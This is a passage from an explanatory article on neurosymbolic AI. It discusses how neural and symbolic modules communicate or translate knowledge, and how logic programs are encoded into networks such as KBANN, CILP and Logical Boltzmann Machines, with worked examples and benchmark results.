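# Communication and translation between neural and symbolic modules in AI

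## Neural and symbolic representations, and the call to study translation between them

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic systems. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting many numerical settings. A symbolic system, such as a logic program or a proof checker, stores knowledge as explicit formulas, rules or code and reasons by manipulating them. Neural networks handle messy data such as images and speech well, but people find it hard to read what a network has learned, and it can fail on inputs unlike its training data. Symbolic systems reason exactly, but somebody has to supply the knowledge, and it is very hard to write rules for recognising a handwritten 7.

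Researchers have tried to combine neural and symbolic approaches for more than twenty years, in two main ways. In a hybrid system, a network and a separate symbolic program exchange messages. In an integrated system, the network itself does the reasoning, so researchers have to translate symbolic knowledge into network form, and they usually also want to translate what the network has learned back into symbolic form. Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb wrote in *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) that the difference between hybrid and integrated systems "should be at the centre of the debate in the next decade". They had by then worked on integrated systems for two decades and, more recently, on hybrid ones.

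### What a network computes and what a rule states

*Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) gives the example of looking at two images of handwritten digits and deciding whether the first digit is greater than the second. It also gives an easier example, in which the images show towers of blocks and the answer is visible in the picture. The shapes of the digits do not show that 8 is greater than 3, so a network has to learn the order of the digits from the labels on the training images.

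The network receives the brightness of each pixel as a number. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Each layer of neurons feeds the next until a final neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1, say 0.93, which can be read as the network's confidence that the first digit is greater. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights. The loss function measures how far each output is from the correct label, and gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This works only where the loss is differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with the weights. Ordinary logic does not meet that condition, because its statements flip from false to true with nothing in between.

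A logician would state part of what there is to know about "greater than" in one line:

∀X, Y, Z: GreaterThan(X, Y) ∧ GreaterThan(Y, Z) → GreaterThan(X, Z)

This line means that if one object is greater than a second, and the second is greater than a third, then the first is greater than the third, a property called transitivity. It is written in first-order logic, which has variables (X, Y, Z), relations (GreaterThan) and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Propositional logic is simpler and has only whole statements, such as "image 1 shows a greater digit than image 2", each true or false. One can restate the rule in propositional logic by writing it out once for every triple of objects, a step called grounding. But this takes 10³ = 1,000 copies for ten objects and a million for a hundred, and the copies do not cover any object outside the list.

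With the rule, a symbolic system needs few facts. Given the nine facts that 9 exceeds 8, 8 exceeds 7 and so on down to 0, it derives the other 36 true comparisons among the ten digits. For a hundred objects in order, 99 facts yield the remaining 4,851 comparisons. d'Avila Garcez stresses that such reasoning stays correct for any number of objects, whereas a network that feeds its own approximate answers back in as inputs compounds its errors. If each step in a chain of fifty is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time.

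He goes further and writes that an approximate symbolic description of a network "eliminates the accumulation of errors". That is true of the reasoning steps but not of the facts they use. If the network wrongly outputs that 3 exceeds 8, the rule, applied to this output and the correct facts that 8 exceeds 5 and 5 exceeds 3, implies that 3 exceeds itself. Elsewhere in the article, d'Avila Garcez grants that a description extracted from a network holds only up to its fidelity, which is how often its output matches the network's.

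The hard part for a learner is acquiring the rule. As d'Avila Garcez and Lamb point out, a system that learns from data would in theory have to see every possible case to be sure of a "for all" statement. In practice, it must generalize after enough examples and be ready to revise its conclusion. A "there exists" statement is trivial to learn, since one example is enough, but more awkward to reason from, because the reasoner has to introduce an arbitrary name for the thing that exists. They take this as a sign that learning and reasoning systems have complementary strengths.

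### Localist and distributed representation

The same paper proposes replacing the debate over neurons versus symbols with the question of how a system represents its concepts. In a localist representation, each concept has its own identifier, such as the symbol 7 or a single neuron. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of values across many neurons, which can be written as a vector (a list of numbers). In the middle layers of a typical digit classifier, an image of a seven produces a pattern across all the neurons of a layer, and a sloppier seven produces a similar pattern. No single neuron in these layers stands for "seven". The final layer, however, is usually localist, with one neuron for each of the ten digits. The distinction between localist and distributed representations is therefore not the same as the one between logic and networks, although most symbolic systems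 are localist and most of the processing in a modern network is distributed.

Vectors have an advantage in learning because similar things get similar vectors. *Neurocompositional computing* (2022) illustrates this with the words "lock" and "fasten". They appear in similar contexts in the training text, so training gives them similar vectors, and what the network learns about one carries over to the other. To a program that manipulates symbols, the identifier 7 is no more similar to 8 than to 2 unless a rule or fact makes it so. The advantage of symbols is that a variable X can stand for any object, including one that no training image showed, and it keeps standing for the same object throughout a computation.

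d'Avila Garcez and Lamb read the success of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) as evidence that distributed representations and gradient descent are the better means of learning. They read the trouble that networks have with extrapolation, explanation and goal-directed reasoning as evidence that something must connect them to localist representations. Their simplest case is a network that has learned the function f(x) = x. Once somebody knows that this is what the network computes, it makes sense to use the formula, which is exact for every x, and one could argue that the network is then superfluous.

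### The 2020 passage and its two options

By 2020 researchers had shown that networks could compute propositional logic, several non-classical logics and fragments of first-order logic, but not first-order logic in full, a limit that the computer scientist John McCarthy had called their "propositional fixation". Logic Tensor Networks, a method that d'Avila Garcez helped to develop, gets around this limit by putting the logical statement into the loss function instead of the network's structure. In the digit example, training would add a penalty whenever the network's outputs for three images clash with transitivity, such as 0.9 for the first over the second, 0.9 for the second over the third, but only 0.1 for the first over the third. The rule guides training, but the network does not carry out the logical derivation itself. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb write that the trained network and the logic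 then become "communicating modules of a hybrid system". They contrast this communication with translating one representation into the other, which they call "a more integrative approach", and they want this contrast to be at the centre of debate.

The passage is easy to misread because both sides of its distinction involve translation. The paper also describes Logic Tensor Networks as translating logical statements, but into the loss function. The two sides differ in whether the reasoning happens inside the network or in a symbolic program next to it. Logic in the loss function is a borderline case, and the paper is inconsistent about it. A page later, it lists the same technique among the forms of integration. It also ranks Logic Tensor Networks as more integrated than DeepProbLog, in which a network supplies probabilities to a logic program, and less integrated than systems that try to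 prove theorems inside the network. This ranking treats integration as a matter of degree, which fits the systems of the time better than a sharp division would.

The authors later reduce the choice to two main options. In Option 1, researchers translate symbols into a network and the network does the reasoning. A symbolic description of the network is still desirable, for explanation, for trust and for communication with users. In Option 2, the network interacts with a symbolic system that does the reasoning, which by definition requires an interface, the form in which messages pass between the two. They say that Option 2 "may be the best option in practice", because learning is continuous and approximate while reasoning is apparently discrete and exact. They add that research on approximate reasoning inside networks had only just begun, though early efforts had not looked promising in practical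 efficiency. (A third option drops the network altogether, for cases where experts can supply the knowledge and the user wants exact answers. The authors would still have its users compare their results with deep learning.)

In a footnote, they explain their divided sympathies, describing themselves as "acutely aware of the tension between principled integration and practical value". They see scientific value in finding out how far integration can go, because logic offers well-studied structures that can serve as a benchmark for the power of networks. But someone with a specific problem to solve may prefer to use an existing knowledge base alongside a network. The footnote's example is unification, the procedure by which a logic program finds substitutions that make two expressions identical. To match GreaterThan(X, 3) with GreaterThan(7, Y), it sets X to 7 and Y to 3. They conclude that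 a practical system should probably leave unification to the symbolic side for now, because symbolic programs do it efficiently and networks have great difficulty with it.

None of this amounts to a preference for separate modules as such. The paper closes with a recipe that uses both options:

1. A network learns from data by gradient descent.
2. The network can also carry out efficient forms of propositional reasoning itself.
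3. A symbolic system does the first-order reasoning and the extrapolation, working from descriptions that an algorithm has extracted from the trained network.
4. The resulting symbols serve as constraints when the network trains further.

For the digits, a network would learn to compare pairs of images, and an extraction algorithm would query it to derive the rule of transitivity. A symbolic reasoner would apply that rule to any number of objects, and the rule would then be added to the loss function for the next round of training. The reasoning happens outside the network, as in Option 2, but the symbolic module's content is a translation of what the network learned, unlike in a hybrid system whose rules a programmer wrote. The paper's advice near the end, to "translate back and forth between representations", would make little sense if the two sides were only meant to exchange messages.

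The wording that contrasts communicating modules with translation comes from the December 2020 preprint. Garcez and Lamb (2023) published the journal version as *Neurosymbolic AI* in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, with a revised abstract that has a somewhat narrower aim. The revised abstract aims to identify the key ingredients of neurosymbolic systems rather than those of "the next wave of AI systems", and it adds commonsense reasoning and causal explanation to the perspectives from which the paper looks ahead. Both abstracts focus on research that combines network learning with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning "in a principled way".

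### Translating a body of knowledge and translating a message

In this literature, "translation" refers to two different operations. The first converts a whole body of knowledge. Encoding turns symbolic knowledge into a network's structure, weights or training objective, and extraction turns what a trained network has learned into rules, a decision tree or a program. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb compare encoding to a compiler and extraction to a decompiler. The second operation converts a single message while the system is running. For example, a network takes two images as input and outputs GreaterThan(image1, image2) with confidence 0.93, a judgement about that pair that a symbolic program can use.

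Converting a body of knowledge and converting a single message can succeed or fail independently. Researchers check an encoding by proving that the network computes what the rules prescribe, and an extracted description by its fidelity to the network. They check a message by whether the symbol is right for the input. A network could report every pair of digits correctly even if no one could extract transitivity from it, and a perfectly encoded rule does not help if the network misclassifies a 1 as a 7. A hybrid system only needs to convert messages. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb contrast communication between modules with translation, which is the conversion of bodies of knowledge.

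This larger kind of translation was the field's defining method well before 2020. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and colleagues, 2017), a survey, lists three purposes for translation algorithms: to implement a logic in a network, to characterise a network in logical terms, and to build a hybrid learning system with features of both. The third purpose shows that people in the field also used translation to build hybrids. The survey also reports theoretical grounds for thinking the project can succeed. In practice, researchers regard networks and symbolic systems as equivalent in what they can compute, and the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proved in 2005 that networks with distributed representations have, in principle, substantially the same problem-solving power as certain symbolic systems. But Leitgeb's result establishes only that a counterpart exists,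 and does not provide the method that someone with a trained network would need to find it.

### Kautz's six types

The computer scientist Henry Kautz offered a finer classification in a lecture in February 2020. As d'Avila Garcez and Lamb present it, the types are:

1. Standard deep learning in which the input and output happen to consist of symbols, as in translation between human languages.
2. A network loosely coupled to a symbolic problem solver, as in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, which combines networks with a search through possible moves.
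3. A network that does one task, such as detecting objects, and passes its results to a symbolic system that does another, such as answering questions about them.
4. A network whose training set has symbolic knowledge compiled into it. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb add networks whose initial structure and weights encode the knowledge.
5. A network with a logical rule acting as a soft constraint on its loss function, as in Logic Tensor Networks.
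6. A network that performs true symbolic reasoning internally.

Types 2 and 3 are hybrid systems, and Type 6 is the fully integrated system of Option 1. The 2020 paper described early examples of Type 6 but no full version that could handle combinatorial reasoning, in which the number of possibilities to search grows rapidly with the problem's size. It suggested that the tension between effective learning and sound reasoning might favour Types 3 to 5 in practice.

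Type 1 was contentious from the start, and large language models (networks that generate text one word or word fragment at a time) have made it more so, because on a generous reading they all qualify. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb called its inclusion something that "some may argue is a stretch". Five years later d'Avila Garcez argued more bluntly that having symbols as input and output does not make a language model neurosymbolic, any more than writing a network in the programming language Python does. He does count a model that writes code if it is combined with a system that manipulates the symbols. Kautz's own interests have moved in that direction. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes his project as giving language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools, so the model and the tools are separate modules.

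### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Translation had been one side of the debate, but in December 2025 d'Avila Garcez made it part of the definition of the field. Neurosymbolic AI, he writes, "can be defined pragmatically as the application of the neurosymbolic cycle", in which one algorithm turns a symbolic system into a network and another turns a trained network into a symbolic description. In the version of the cycle that Besold and colleagues gave in 2017, reasoning meant running the network, and extraction came afterwards. In the 2025 version, extraction from a partly trained network comes first, then formal reasoning works on the extracted description, and the results go back into the network. Reasoning now happens outside the network, as the 2020 recipe proposed for first-order logic.

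The new definition does not fit well with the rest of his article. One kind of hybrid system he counts as neurosymbolic uses a symbolic proof assistant to check a language model's output, but such a system need not encode a body of knowledge in the network or extract one from it. He also calls extraction the main bottleneck of the cycle and says that for networks the size of a language model it is "a daunting task, if not impossible". To get around this, he proposes extracting knowledge from small parts of a network while it trains. If that does not scale, a definition based on the cycle would exclude much of what people now call neurosymbolic.

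A rival definition does without the cycle. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, start from the same phrase about principled integration in the 2023 journal version, but put the link between the two sides in the truth assignments, the possible ways of marking each statement true or false. A logic function selects the assignments that satisfy a formula, a belief function (usually a network) gives each one a weight, and inference adds up the products:

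F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω), summed over the assignments ω

where φ is the formula, l the logic function and b the belief function. (The general version replaces the sum with an integral.) Take three digit images, and let the network give probability 0.9 that the first exceeds the second, 0.8 that the second exceeds the third and 0.7 that the first exceeds the third. The three statements have eight possible truth assignments, and transitivity rules out just one, in which the first two are true and the third is false. If one treats the statements as independent, that assignment has weight 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, so the rule holds with probability 0.784. De Smet and De Raedt fit more than two dozen systems into this scheme, including both DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, the latter by letting truth take values between 0 and 1. On their account a system is neurosymbolic because of how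 it combines logic and belief when it draws an inference, and no one has to convert a network into rules.

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb themselves took a broader line in 2026, as two of the seventeen authors of a paper that came out of a seminar the previous November. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, describe systems along four scales: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The old choice between Options 1 and 2 survives on the reasoning scale, where reasoning encoded in a network's structure and weights occupies one position and a network that calls on symbolic computation another. Interfacing gets a scale of its own. The authors define it as establishing shared representations through which agents, human or computational, can exchange information, and they distinguish five positions:

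| Position | Examples from the paper | What the digit network might pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Pure embeddings | A network's internal vectors | Its raw vector for each image |
| Weakly structured | Attention patterns, groups of neurons | The group of neurons active for "greater" |
| Mixed | Graphs, causal models, natural language | A graph with an arrow from each digit to every smaller one |
| Structured symbolic | Logic programs, annotated code, structured data files | A data record listing each pair and the result |
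| Pure symbolic | Knowledge with an unambiguous formal meaning | A first-order formula with a defined interpretation |

This improves on the 2020 contrast, which conflated where reasoning happens with the form in which knowledge passes. The two can vary separately, and the form can even depend on which way the knowledge passes. Chiatti and colleagues note that a user can give new lemmas (intermediate results) to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for machine-checked mathematical proofs, but that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a lemma of its own.

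The drawback of the broader line is a looser idea of what counts as symbolic. For Chiatti and colleagues, it can be any computer program. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the field a "broad church" and leave open whether adding a Python interpreter to a language model counts in the same way as adding a solver for logical formulas. The answer affects how much of current AI counts as neurosymbolic. It matters less for engineering, where the form of the interface has consequences regardless of what the program behind it is called.

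One of those consequences is a trade-off between interfacing and learning. An explicit symbol is easy to inspect, but it can block gradient descent. If the network passes on GreaterThan(image1, image2) as either true or false, a small change in its weights usually leaves the message unchanged, which gives the training procedure no indication of which way to adjust them. Chiatti and colleagues see the same problem in industry, where products commonly surround perception networks with hand-written code that holds the domain rules, and learning cannot reach that code. They concede that such products work and that the lack of formal neurosymbolic methods has not hindered them. They hope to add an interface through which gradients can pass, "ideally without sacrificing the engineering benefits of modularity".

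## Writing logic into a neural network

For a network to do the reasoning itself, as in Option 1 of the 2020 paper, somebody has to build one that behaves as the rules prescribe. The most direct way is to choose its connections and weights before any training, though researchers can also put the rules into the training objective. One argument for choosing the weights in advance is that a network starting from random weights must waste time learning relationships that people already understand (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025, *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*). Reasoning can also run in parallel, because all the neurons in a layer update together. With one neuron per rule and suitable hardware, applying a thousand rules takes no longer than applying one.

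The other attraction is the possibility of proving that the translation is correct. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) describes the ideal as a translation algorithm with a theorem showing that the resulting network reasons correctly about the knowledge. Training that network on data should then give higher accuracy or faster learning than training on data alone.

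d'Avila Garcez and Odense acknowledge an objection, for which they cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton: progress has tended to come from leaving networks free to find patterns without expert guidance. They reply that encoded knowledge has to stay open to revision, since it is often partial or wrong, and that the unreliability of purely data-driven learning and its appetite for data and energy suggest that expert knowledge may still help. They also concede that further training can erase an encoded rule.

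### Applying every rule at once

The oldest family of encodings starts from logic programs. Consider a program with two rules and one fact:

- C if A
- C if B
- A

The immediate consequence operator of a program P, written T_P, takes a set of statements assumed to be true and returns the statements that P derives from them by applying every rule once. If nothing is assumed, it returns only the fact, so T_P(∅) = {A}. The second application uses the first rule and gives T_P({A}) = {A, C}. A third application returns {A, C} again, so this set is a fixed point of the operator.

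The fixed point is the program's meaning because it contains everything the rules can derive and nothing else. Each statement entered the set because some rule or fact justified it, and the sequence stopped only when there was nothing left to add. B never enters, so it is false, because a logic program treats whatever it cannot derive as false. Some programs have several fixed points. The program "D if E, E if D" has two, one in which both statements are false and one in which both are true. In the second, D and E are justified only by each other. Starting from the empty set gives the smallest fixed point, in which both are false, and this is the program's meaning.

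*A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) gives a four-neuron network for the program with A, B and C. Three neurons stand for the three statements, and a hidden neuron h stands for "A or B". Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called its bias, then outputs 1 if the total is at least 0 and 0 otherwise.

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Bias | Outputs 1 when |
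|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1 | always, because A is a fact |
| B | none | −1 | never, because no rule concludes B |
| h | 1 from A, 1 from B | −1 | A or B was 1 |
| C | 1 from h | −1 | h was 1 |

The example starts the network in the state (A, B, h, C) = (0, 1, 0, 1), which contradicts the program because the fact A is false and the unsupported statement B is true. All four neurons then update together, each using the previous values of the others.

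| Update | A | B | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First | 1 ≥ 0, so 1 | −1 < 0, so 0 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so 1 | 0 − 1 = −1, so 0 |
| Second | 1 ≥ 0, so 1 | −1 < 0, so 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so 1 | 1 − 1 = 0, so 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

C briefly goes to 0 because its input comes from h, which was 0 at the start. A signal takes two updates to travel from A or B through h to C, so two updates of the network correspond to one application of T_P. After the second update, the network stays in the state (1, 0, 1, 1), where A and C are true and B is false, which matches the fixed point.

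The same approach works for any propositional program. Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke published the general construction in 1994, and *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*, by Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda, later extended it. The network needs only one hidden neuron per rule. This neuron receives weight 1 from each non-negated condition and −1 from each negated one, and its bias is minus the number of non-negated conditions, so it outputs 1 only if the whole rule applies. The output neuron for a statement receives weight 1 from every rule that concludes it and has bias −1, so it outputs 1 if at least one of those rules applies. Feeding the outputs back in as inputs applies T_P again.

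Hitzler and colleagues prove that the hidden layer is necessary, even for programs without negation. Their example includes the rules "A if C and D" and "A if E and F". A single neuron cannot compute A directly from C, D, E and F, because its weights would have to meet contradictory requirements. The weights from C and D must add up to at least the neuron's threshold, and so must those from E and F, so the four weights must total at least twice the threshold. But the weights from C and E must add up to less than the threshold, and so must those from D and F, so the same four weights must total less than twice the threshold.

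Computing T_P correctly does not guarantee that the network settles. If the program "D if E, E if D" starts with only D true, the two statements swap values forever. Hitzler and colleagues show that the network settles if the distance between truth assignments can be measured in such a way that every application of T_P brings any two of them closer by at least a fixed factor. The program then has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application leads there from any starting state. This holds for acyclic programs, whose statements can be numbered so that every conclusion has a higher number than its conditions. In the first example, A and B can have number 0 and C number 1, which is why the network recovered from a wrong start.

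An acyclic propositional program settles after at most as many applications of the operator as it has levels. Because the network applies all the rules in parallel, adding rules to a level does not raise this limit, though a long chain of reasoning still takes many applications. For programs with first-order variables, networks of this kind can in general only approximate the operator.

### Training a network that starts from rules

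The neurons in these constructions jump from 0 to 1, so gradient descent cannot train them. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, solved this problem with KBANN, a system whose neurons rise smoothly from 0 to 1. They credit earlier researchers with turning rules into neurons and describe their contribution as training the networks afterwards.

KBANN gives each connection from an unnegated condition a weight of ω and each connection from a negated condition a weight of −ω. If the rule has P unnegated conditions, the neuron's threshold is (P − ½)ω. Towell and Shavlik found that ω = 4 worked well. For "A if B, C, D and not E", the threshold is then 2.5 × 4 = 10. When B, C and D are true and E is false, the weighted sum is 12, two above the threshold, and the neuron outputs 0.88. If D becomes false or E becomes true, the sum drops to 8 and the output to 0.12.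 When two rules with several conditions lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own neuron, for the reason shown in Hitzler and colleagues' proof.

The rules may be incomplete, so KBANN adds inputs missing from them and connections with weight zero, which training can strengthen. The user can also ask for extra hidden neurons. It also adds a little random noise to all the weights to break symmetries. Training then uses backpropagation, the standard way to compute how each weight affects the loss. Towell and Shavlik had to change the loss function because a network built from rules starts out confident, and the usual squared error makes only small corrections to answers that are confident but wrong.

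The first test of KBANN was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long, and the fourteen rules came from the biological literature. The rules alone did not recognise a single promoter, but they were a very useful starting point for training. With about 15 training examples, KBANN's error rate was within five percentage points of its error rate with 80, whereas an ordinary network needed more than 50 examples to come similarly close to its own best.

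The wiring alone does not explain this advantage, because networks that Towell and Shavlik built with the same structure but random weights did worse on new sequences. KBANN's error rate was also at least five points lower than those of EITHER and Labyrinth-k, which learn from rules and examples without turning the rules into a network. Part of this gap arose because backpropagation was the better learning method on these data. But KBANN also improved more on its underlying learning method than the other two systems did on theirs, so it made better use of the rules.

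In the second test, the encoded rules made up for scarce training data but gave no advantage when data were plentiful. The task was to find, in 3,190 DNA sequences, where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA before making a protein. With few training examples, KBANN's error rate was again about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's. With the largest training set, it was two points higher. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept the network from reaching a very different solution, and also note that the rules were sparse.

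KBANN accepts only acyclic propositional rules. The Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming system, or CILP, made the fixed-point construction trainable. *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (Garcez and Zaverucha, 1999) presents it as a method for refining an existing theory, with applications in computational biology. According to *Theory Refinement in Neural Networks*, a chapter on the system, an algorithm translates a propositional logic program into a network, which is trained on examples and computes the stable model of the program it was given or has learned. The stable model extends the fixed-point idea to programs with negation. It is a set of true statements that the program derives again when one uses that set to decide every "not". For the single rule "D if not E", the stable model is {D}, because nothing supports E.

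Many scientific data sets describe relations, such as which atoms in a molecule share a bond, but a propositional network has no variables to represent the atoms. *Relational Learning by Using Bottom Clauses into C-IL2P* (França, 2012) extended the system to such data under the name CILP++. CILP++ converts relational descriptions into propositional features before passing them to the network. For example, "Some carbon atom in this molecule has a bond with a nitrogen atom" could become one input that is either 0 or 1. This makes the data usable, but the network still treats each statement as a single unit.

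### Making true assignments cheap

The networks above infer only from conditions to conclusions. Given "B if A", they can infer B from A, but not that A is false when B is false. Energy-based encodings remove this restriction by using networks whose connections have the same weight in both directions, such as Hopfield networks. Every state of such a network has an energy, a number that depends on the weights, and updating one neuron at a time never increases it. The network therefore settles in a state where no change to a single neuron would lower the energy. To encode a formula, one chooses the weights so that the assignments that satisfy it have the lowest energy.

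Penalty logic, which the computer scientist Gadi Pinkas developed in the 1990s, applies this idea to rules that may conflict. Each rule has a weight, an assignment pays that weight for every rule it violates, and the best assignments are those with the lowest total. As d'Avila Garcez and Odense explain, every set of weighted rules corresponds to the energy function of a Hopfield network, and every such energy function to a set of weighted rules. Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Logical Boltzmann Machines*, repeat a classic example about Richard Nixon:

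- 1000: if this is Nixon, he is a Republican.
- 1000: if this is Nixon, he is a Quaker.
- 10: if he is a Republican, he is not a pacifist.
- 10: if he is a Quaker, he is a pacifist.

If we fix "this is Nixon" as true, denying that he is a Republican carries a penalty of 1,000, as does denying that he is a Quaker, so the network makes both true. Saying that he is a pacifist then adds a penalty of 10, and so does denying it. In penalty logic, the two assignments with the lowest total penalty therefore both make Nixon a Republican and a Quaker, and differ only on whether he is a pacifist. In classical logic, the four rules and the fact would be contradictory, and every statement would follow from them.

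The difficult part is building the network, because a connection joins two neurons and so can only represent a product of two values. This is enough for "A or B but not both", where the penalty 1 − A − B + 2AB is 0 when exactly one of the statements is true and 1 otherwise. But the formula "C is true exactly when A or B but not both is true" produces a term with ABC. The network then needs either connections that join three neurons at once or extra neurons that reduce the term to pairs. Tran and d'Avila Garcez go through several rounds of adding neurons before they reach a form that a restricted Boltzmann machine can use. This machine has a visible layer and a hidden layer, with connections only between the layers, which makes it easier to train.

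Their alternative, the Logical Boltzmann Machine, avoids those rounds by first rewriting the formula. It becomes a list of conjunctions joined by "or", of which at most one can be true at a time. Each conjunction gets one hidden neuron h and contributes the following term to the energy:

−h × (number of its unnegated statements that are true − number of its negated statements that are true − number of its unnegated statements + ε)

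where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. If the conjunction is true, the bracket equals ε, and setting h to 1 lowers the energy by ε. If it is false, the bracket is negative, so setting h to 1 would raise the energy and the best choice is 0.

"A or B but not both" becomes (A and not B) or (B and not A). With ε = 0.5, its energy is

E = −h₁(A − B − 0.5) − h₂(B − A − 0.5)

| A | B | First term | Second term | Best (h₁, h₂) | Lowest energy | Formula |
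|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5h₁ | 0.5h₂ | (0, 0) | 0 | false |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5h₁ | 1.5h₂ | (1, 0) | −0.5 | true |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5h₁ | −0.5h₂ | (0, 1) | −0.5 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5h₁ | 0.5h₂ | (0, 0) | 0 | false |

Both satisfying assignments have energy −0.5, and the other two have energy 0. Tran and d'Avila Garcez prove that this works for every propositional formula. For the formula with C, the method saves labour but still needs four hidden neurons, the same number as their version of the penalty-logic network.

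Requiring that at most one conjunction be true prevents double counting but can make the formula longer. "A or B" does not meet this requirement, because both parts can be true. Listing every row of the truth table that makes an "or" of ten statements true would take 1,023 conjunctions. The paper's method instead rewrites "A or B" as "A, or (B and not A)" and continues in the same way for further statements, so ten statements need only ten conjunctions. An if-then rule with three conditions needs four. Converting some formulas still takes a lot of computation, so Tran and colleagues add a way to encode a long list of "or" clauses one clause at a time.

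To reason with the finished network, one fixes the known values and lets the rest vary by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks new random values for the hidden neurons and then for the unknown statements. The sampling favors low-energy states, but sometimes only weakly. In the example above, at a temperature of 1 (the setting that controls how random the choices are), the network would be in one of the two satisfying states only about 56% of the time. Multiplying all the weights by a "confidence value" of 5 raises this to about 92%. The proof concerns which states have the lowest energy, and sampling can still fail to find them.

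### What the Logical Boltzmann Machine experiments found

Tran and d'Avila Garcez tested the search on formulas that require M statements to be true together with at least one of N others. For M = 20 and N = 10, there are about a billion possible assignments, of which 1,023 satisfy the formula. The sampler found all of them in about 68 seconds, after about 7.5 million samples, or 0.75% of the possibilities by their count. Every assignment it accepted was correct, but this is not very informative because the sampler accepted a sample only if its energy was low enough, which for these formulas amounts to checking whether the sample satisfies them.

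The fraction drops to 0.37% for M = 30, but 0.37% of a trillion assignments is still about four billion samples. The formulas are also easy for a symbolic program, which can set the M statements to true and list the combinations of the rest. Tran and colleagues also tried random satisfiability problems, a standard test in which the solver looks for any assignment that satisfies a long list of clauses. Gibbs sampling worked for fewer than 40 variables, and gradient-based search tended to get stuck above 20. Two general-purpose optimisation methods coped with up to 100, which Tran and colleagues describe as well below what symbolic solvers can do. They hope that more parallel hardware and better search strategies will help, but so far the network's parallelism has not made it competitive with symbolic solvers.

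The learning experiments are more favourable. They used seven long-standing benchmark data sets from inductive logic programming (learning logical rules from examples). Mutagenesis is about whether a molecule causes mutations, KRK covers chess endgames with a king and rook against a king, and UW-CSE describes students, professors and courses. The other four contain comparisons of drug designs for Alzheimer's disease on different properties. The experiments compared the method with Aleph (a symbolic system that learns rules), CILP++ and a plain restricted Boltzmann machine. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with the 95% confidence intervals that Tran and colleagues give for the two Boltzmann machines.

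| Data set | Aleph | CILP++ | Plain Boltzmann machine | Logical Boltzmann Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 80.85 | 91.70 | 95.55 ± 1.36 | **96.28** ± 1.21 |
| KRK | 99.60 | 98.42 | 99.70 ± 0.11 | **99.80** ± 0.09 |
| UW-CSE | 84.91 | 70.01 | 89.14 ± 0.46 | **89.43** ± 0.42 |
| Alzheimer's, amine | 78.71 | 78.99 | **79.13** ± 1.14 | 78.25 ± 1.07 |
| Alzheimer's, acetyl | **69.46** | 65.47 | 62.93 ± 0.31 | 66.82 ± 0.28 |
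| Alzheimer's, memory | 68.57 | 60.44 | 68.54 ± 0.97 | **71.84** ± 0.88 |
| Alzheimer's, toxic | 80.50 | 81.73 | 82.71 ± 1.18 | **84.95** ± 1.04 |

The Logical Boltzmann Machine scores highest on five of the seven data sets, but on Mutagenesis, KRK and UW-CSE it leads the plain machine by less than one point and the intervals overlap. Encoding helps more clearly on three of the Alzheimer's sets, where the Logical Boltzmann Machine beats the plain machine by two to four points. Aleph scores higher still on one of these, acetyl. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the task depending more on correct background knowledge than on data. The figures for Aleph and CILP++ come from an earlier study, and most of their intervals are much wider (10.5 points either way for Aleph on Mutagenesis).

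The experiment compares two ways of giving a network the same information, by writing it into the weights or by supplying it as training examples. The network with encoded rules was given 2.5% of the available clauses for Mutagenesis and KRK and 10% for the other datasets, plus 50 hidden neurons with random weights. The plain machine had 100 hidden neurons and no encoded rules, but its training examples included the same clauses. Writing the information into the weights was sometimes better and rarely worse. The experiment does not test the use that KBANN's results make most attractive, which is encoding expert knowledge that the data do not show.

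### Compiling programs into transformers

All of these encodings produce small networks of a kind that is now uncommon. Large language models use transformers, which process a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments) and keep a vector for each position. An attention layer lets each position collect information from other positions, and a feedforward layer then transforms each vector separately. In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published RASP, a small programming language whose operations match these two kinds of layer. RASP describes procedures rather than logical rules, but it has the similar aim of having a network carry out a computation that someone has written down.

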